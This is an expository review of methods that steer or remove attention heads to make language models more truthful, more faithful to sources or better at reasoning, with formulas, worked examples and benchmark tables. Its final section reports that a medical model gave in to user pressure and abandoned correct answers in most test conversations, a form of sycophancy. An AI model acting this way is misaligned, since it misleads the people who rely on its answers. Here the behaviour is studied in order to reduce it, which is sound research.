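The best-known steering method is inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They developed it on the first LLaMA models, and tests on newer models have been less favourable. The method learns from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions:

1. Run the model on questions paired with true and false answers, and record every head's output at the last token.
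2. For each head, train a linear probe to tell the true answers from the false ones.
3. Rank the heads by how accurate their probes are on held-out questions, and keep the best $K$.
4. For each of these heads, find the direction that leads from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.
5. While the model writes a new answer, push the head's output in that direction at every token.

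The push is

$$o_t^{(h)} \leftarrow o_t^{(h)} + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

where $\theta_h$ is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Suppose a head's average output is (1.06, 2.08) on true answers and (0.94, 1.92) on false ones. The difference is (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the standard deviation along this direction is 0.1 and the strength is 15, ITI shifts the output by 15 × 0.1 = 1.5, which means adding (0.9, 1.2). This shift is 7.5 times the gap between the two averages and moves the output far outside its usual range, which may be one reason ITI can damage other abilities.

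In the original experiments, the best head's probe was 83.3% accurate, and the researchers steered 48 heads with a strength of 15. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI raised a combined score for truth and informativeness from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score includes informativeness because a model can avoid every false statement by answering "I have no comment". Stronger steering made the answers more truthful but less helpful.

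### Choosing which heads to push

A linear probe can recognise true answers only if some weighted sum of the head's output values separates them from false ones. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this test is too simple, because a head's output mixes information about many things. Its method trains a small non-linear network for each head to turn the head's output into a code of eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. The training rewards codes that preserve the original output and are similar for answers with the same label.

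Two more small networks then learn which codes are typical of true answers and which are typical of false ones. For a new answer with code $x$, the evidence that it is true is

$$r(x) = \log p_{\text{true}}(x) - \log p_{\text{false}}(x)$$

A head's score is the ROC-AUC of this quantity on held-out answers. REAL steers the highest-scoring heads, using the same kind of direction as ITI but pushing harder on heads with higher scores. Training takes about 50 seconds per head, or 14 hours for 1,024 heads trained one at a time.

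The table gives results on TruthfulQA's MC1 measure, the share of questions on which a model assigns the true answer a higher probability than any false answer.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 25.5% | 27.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.9% | 32.9% | 39.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 28.5% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.4% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6% | 36.7% | 42.1% |
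| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 30.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2% | 24.5% | 44.4% |

ITI raised the scores of the three older 7-billion-parameter models and lowered those of the other four. Zhan and colleagues report that REAL improves on ITI by up to 81.5%, but that figure comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model whose score ITI lowered the most. REAL raised that model's unsteered score by 4.2 points.

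Most of the difference between the two methods comes from which heads they change, at least in Llama-2-7B-Chat. With 48 heads, REAL scored 36.9% when it changed every head with equal strength and 37.0% when it adjusted the strength according to each head's score. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two methods' lists of 48 heads had little overlap.

The method for finding the directions can matter more than the choice of heads. LoFiT, which learns its directions through further training instead of taking averages, scored 59.6% on Llama-2-7B-Chat with its own choice of heads and 60.9% with the heads selected by REAL.

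Zhan and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini judge answers the models wrote themselves. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ITI lowered the share of true answers from 76.1% to 57.5%, while REAL raised it to 80.6%. REAL also raised the share of informative answers from 22.7% to 39.8%, so the model did not become more truthful just by refusing to answer.

### Moving away from a damaged copy

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, developed a method that needs no labelled true and false answers. It relies on the finding that models tend to invent answers when their retrieval heads are missing. At each step, DeCoRe computes the probabilities of the next token twice, once with the intact model and once with the strongest retrieval heads set to zero. It then combines the two:

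$$p(x) \propto \exp\bigl[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \alpha \log p_{\text{masked}}(x)\bigr]$$

This equals $p_{\text{base}}(x)$ multiplied by $(p_{\text{base}}(x)/p_{\text{masked}}(x))^\alpha$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A token therefore gains if the intact model gives it a higher probability than the damaged copy does. In the main version, $\alpha$ is the entropy of the intact model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty:

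$$\alpha = -\sum_x p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Suppose a document places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and only two next tokens are possible.

| | "Rome" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Retrieval heads masked | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Combined | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The entropy of the intact model's prediction is about 0.69. For "Rome", the formula gives $0.45^{1.69}/0.20^{0.69} \approx 0.79$, and for "Paris" it gives $0.55^{1.69}/0.80^{0.69} \approx 0.42$. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.65 for "Rome" and 0.35 for "Paris", so the model now follows the document.

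If masking the heads does not change the model's prediction, the formula returns the intact model's probabilities. This may explain why DeCoRe has little effect on questions that a model answers from memory.

In the example, DeCoRe makes the answer more faithful to the source but false. The NQ-Swap test measures the same kind of faithfulness. It replaces the correct answer in each document with another name and counts that name as the right answer.

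### Gains on one test and losses on others

In 2024, Gema and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including the version of DeCoRe in which $\alpha$ depends on entropy. Context-aware decoding, an earlier method, uses a similar contrast but compares the model's predictions with and without the document, so it needs no analysis of heads.

| Test | Unchanged | ITI | DeCoRe | Context-aware decoding |
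|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | 39.4 | 43.7 | 38.4 | – |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 56.6 | 48.4 | 56.4 | – |
| PopQA, little-known subjects from memory | 26.6 | 15.6 | 26.9 | – |
| NQ-Swap, altered documents | 60.6 | 51.1 | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| XSum, factual consistency of summaries | 47.6 | 34.4 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| MemoTrap, instructions that conflict with familiar phrases | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 | – |
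| IFEval, checkable instructions | 70.2 | 52.3 | 68.4 | – |
| MuSiQue, several documents and step-by-step reasoning | 69.8 | 38.3 | 74.5 | 73.0 |

ITI learned its directions from TruthfulQA, the only test in the table on which it helped. It did much less harm in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, where the TriviaQA score fell from 74.8% to 73.5%, but it also lowered that model's MC1 score from 49.6% to 49.0%.

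Zhan and colleagues suggest that ITI fails on some newer models because they use grouped-query attention. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ITI raised the MC1 score of Llama-3-8B, which also uses grouped-query attention. Grouped-query attention also leaves each query head with its own output, which is what ITI changes.

DeCoRe's results are more even, with clear gains on tasks that require the model to use its input and a small loss on IFEval. However, context-aware decoding did better on NQ-Swap, and slightly better on XSum, without using information about retrieval heads. DeCoRe's advantage is that it also works when there is no separate document to remove, as in MemoTrap. Both methods need a second set of predictions at every step, which increases the computation needed to generate text.

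*Inference-Time Intervention* also reports small gains outside TruthfulQA, on multiple-choice versions of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MMLU. Choosing among given answers is easier than writing one, so this format could have hidden some of the damage that Gema and colleagues later found.

But newer models can lose accuracy on multiple-choice tests as well. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, tested ITI on Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B. ITI lowered MMLU scores by 1.9 to 2.8 points and scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, by 6.1 to 7.0 points. Scores on RACE, a reading test, hardly changed.

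Steering can carry over to new tasks in an older model. Zhan and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on two other tests using heads selected on TruthfulQA. On CLUTRR, which asks about family relationships in stories, the score rose from 38.0% to 47.0% with ITI and to 51.3% with REAL. On MQuAKE, whose questions require several linked facts, it rose from 21.0% to 30.4% with ITI and to 36.4% with REAL. Newer models make fewer errors before steering, so strong steering may correct fewer answers and spoil more.

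Miao and colleagues' method, CORAL, adjusts the probabilities of answer options without selecting heads. A probe reads the residual stream for each option and predicts how much that option's probability should rise or fall. If three options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the predicted changes are −0.2, +0.3 and −0.1, the new probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model's choice changes from the first option to the second.

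CORAL raised scores by 1.0 to 3.1 points on MMLU and by 12.7 to 17.4 points on RACE. A probe trained on RACE and CommonsenseQA also raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge from 61.9% to 73.5%. CORAL trains on thousands of labelled questions and is designed for choosing among options, so these gains do not show that heads are the wrong place to intervene. CORAL has not been shown to help a model write its own answers.

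An intervention can also have drawbacks for the task it is meant to improve. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) uses ablation to select 32 heads in a model that describes images. It trains a small set of extra weights for these heads and adjusts the heads during generation. The captions then mention fewer objects that are not in the image, and a comparison with random heads suggests that the choice of heads matters. But they also become shorter and more cautious.

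Suppose one caption names ten objects, two of which are absent from the image, and another names only five, all of them present. The second has no hallucinated objects but leaves out three that the first got right. In the LLaVA experiments, the new method still reduced hallucinations when all methods had the same limit on caption length. But its captions were shorter even under that limit, so length may explain part of the improvement.

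### Removing heads that get in the way

Removing heads needs neither a second run nor a push at every token. The difficulty is finding heads that a task is better off without. Nguyen and colleagues, whose October 2026 study found such heads in three models, used a simple search:

1. Zero each head on its own and score the model on a discovery set of 374 to 2,000 questions.
2. Keep the ten heads whose removal gives the best results.
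3. Try all 165 pairs and triples of these ten.
4. Fix the best single head, pair or triple, and test it on separate questions.

The last step matters because there are hundreds of heads to choose from, and some removals will raise the discovery score by chance. The table gives accuracy on the separate questions before and after removal.

| Task | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
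| Arithmetic | 68.0% → 74.3% | 89.5% → 90.9% | 70.4% → 83.5% |
| MBPP, short programs | 47.8% → 53.0% | 60.4% → 62.2% | 50.4% → 52.0% |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 78.7% → 81.3% | 80.2% → 82.4% | 82.6% → 84.9% |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 71.6% → 73.8% | 75.0% → 76.7% | 75.8% → 77.1% |

The gain on MBPP in SmolLM3 is eight more programs out of 500, which could be chance, but the 13-point gain on arithmetic is too large to explain that way. The results cover only the task that each removal was chosen to improve, so they do not show whether it harms performance on other tasks.

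Nguyen and colleagues' toy model shows why removing a head might have a downside. In task A, the model sees features $U$ and $V$, and the right answer is $bV$. In task B, it sees $U$ and $W$, and the right answer is $aU + cW$. The model should therefore ignore $U$ in task A but use it in task B. One head carries a compromise weight for $U$, so removing that head helps one task and harms the other.

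Removing the head that carries $U$ leaves $V$ and $W$ intact only if other heads carry them. The toy model has three heads, and its designers did not assign features to them. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if training starts from very small random weights, each feature ends up almost entirely in one head, and each head is equally likely to get it. The probability that the head with $U$ has neither $V$ nor $W$ is therefore $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$.

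If the same head also carries $V$, removing it can make task A worse. With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, task A's squared error would rise from 1 to 9, because the model would lose the feature it needs along with the distraction. If the head carries $U$ and $W$ instead, task A still improves, but task B loses both of its features.

In the toy model, the weight on $U$ cannot depend on the task. A real language model can often infer the task from the prompt, and could learn to use a feature for one task but not another. The toy model is therefore most relevant where a real model has not learned to separate two tasks completely.

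### Heads that affect one another

Nguyen and colleagues' search can miss heads that are useful to remove only as a group, because a head is unlikely to reach the top ten if removing it alone changes nothing. Self-repair could hide useful removals in the same way.

Interactions between heads also limit how many one can usefully steer. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, REAL's MC1 score rose from 30.9% with one head steered to 40.7% with 30, then fell to 29.7% with 200. Steering all 1,024 heads equally strongly gave 17.8%, below the unsteered model's 28.5%. The added heads were less closely related to truthfulness, but each also increased the total amount of steering, and steering heads in early layers changed the input to later ones. JuICE runs the model twice to account for some of these changes.

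The best number of retrieval heads to mask in DeCoRe depends on the task, so it can't be chosen from a ranking of heads alone. Gema and colleagues found that masking more heads tended to improve results on XSum and MemoTrap but worsen them on NQ-Swap, IFEval and questions answered from memory.

### Steering towards correct reasoning

A head can contain information about whether an answer will be correct, even if researchers can't use that head to correct a wrong answer. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri et al., October 2026) showed this with a number puzzle. The model must combine some of six given numbers to reach a target, and it can go back if it takes a wrong step.

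In one puzzle, the model must make 425 from the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. It can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75, but if it starts by multiplying 6 by 75, it can no longer reach the target without undoing that step. The researchers can calculate after every step whether a solution is still possible, so they don't need a judge to label the reasoning.

The model trained for this study had only 3 million parameters and 22 heads, which made it practical to test many interventions. Early in the solution, probes could predict better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their ROC-AUC reached about 0.94 by the end. The directions found in attention heads were also more stable from one step to the next than those found elsewhere in the model.

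The researchers then steered the heads with three kinds of direction: the weights of a probe, the difference between average outputs as in ITI, and a vector trained specifically to make a correct final answer more likely. These are some of the results on 256 puzzles:

| Direction | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 5 | 4 |
| Vector trained for correct answers | 5 | 3 |
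| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. A real gain of one percentage point would be only two or three puzzles, so the test could have missed a small benefit. But changing the number of heads, the strength of the steering or where in the solution it was applied did not produce a consistent benefit either. Steering before every calculation, or at several kinds of step, changed more answers, mostly from right to wrong.

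The pushes did change the length of the model's solutions and how often it backtracked. They may have failed because different puzzles need different corrections. The model may need to multiply 10 by 50 in one puzzle and add 6 to 75 in the next, and a fixed push cannot specify which step is needed. Steering may work better on TruthfulQA because many of its questions need the same kind of change, such as rejecting a popular belief.

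The experiment covers one very small model and one kind of puzzle, so it does not rule out improving reasoning by steering. Nwadike and colleagues cite earlier studies that raised accuracy indirectly, by changing behaviours such as how often a model reconsiders its approach. The new result is evidence against choosing heads for an intervention only because a probe can predict correctness from them.

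### Intervening only when there is a problem

ITI applies the same push to every answer, including those that were already right. DeCoRe makes a larger correction when the model is less certain. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 74.1% on MemoTrap, against 69.5% with a fixed correction strength $\alpha$. The fixed version did slightly better on IFEval (69.1% against 68.4%) and TriviaQA (56.9% against 56.4%).

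Uncertainty is also a poor guide to how much correction is needed when a model is confident and wrong. If the model gives a false answer a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06, so DeCoRe makes almost no correction.

A detector can instead check for a particular problem, as MACI does for conflicts between a question and a picture. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) used two detectors in a system that answers questions about patients' records. One checks for false claims in the user's latest message, and the other for pressure to change a correct answer. Giving in to such pressure is called sycophancy.

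They also chose heads more strictly than ITI does. They ranked heads by probe accuracy, took the top 48 for hallucination and the top 24 for sycophancy, and kept only those whose removal affected the behaviour. This excludes heads that carry information about the behaviour but have no measurable effect on it, although it could also exclude heads that have backups.

For each remaining head, the push is

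$$o_t^{(h)} \leftarrow o_t^{(h)} + \alpha\,s\,\rho(t)\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

where $s$ is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and $\rho(t)$ makes the push fade after the first few tokens of the answer. With $\alpha = 6$, $\sigma_h = 0.1$ and $s = 0.8$, the push starts at 0.48 if $\rho$ is 1. If the detector finds no problem, $s$ is 0 and the model's answer does not change. The push acts mainly on the opening because that is where the model usually accepts or rejects the user's claim.

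The researchers tested the method on MedGemma, a medical model from Google with 4 billion parameters. Without steering, it gave in to pressure in 570 of 600 conversations. Steering made it hold out longer in 551 cases, which is a large effect, though it could still give in later. The method also depends on its detectors, which can miss a false claim and leave the model unsteered, or raise a false alarm and trigger steering when the answer may already be right.
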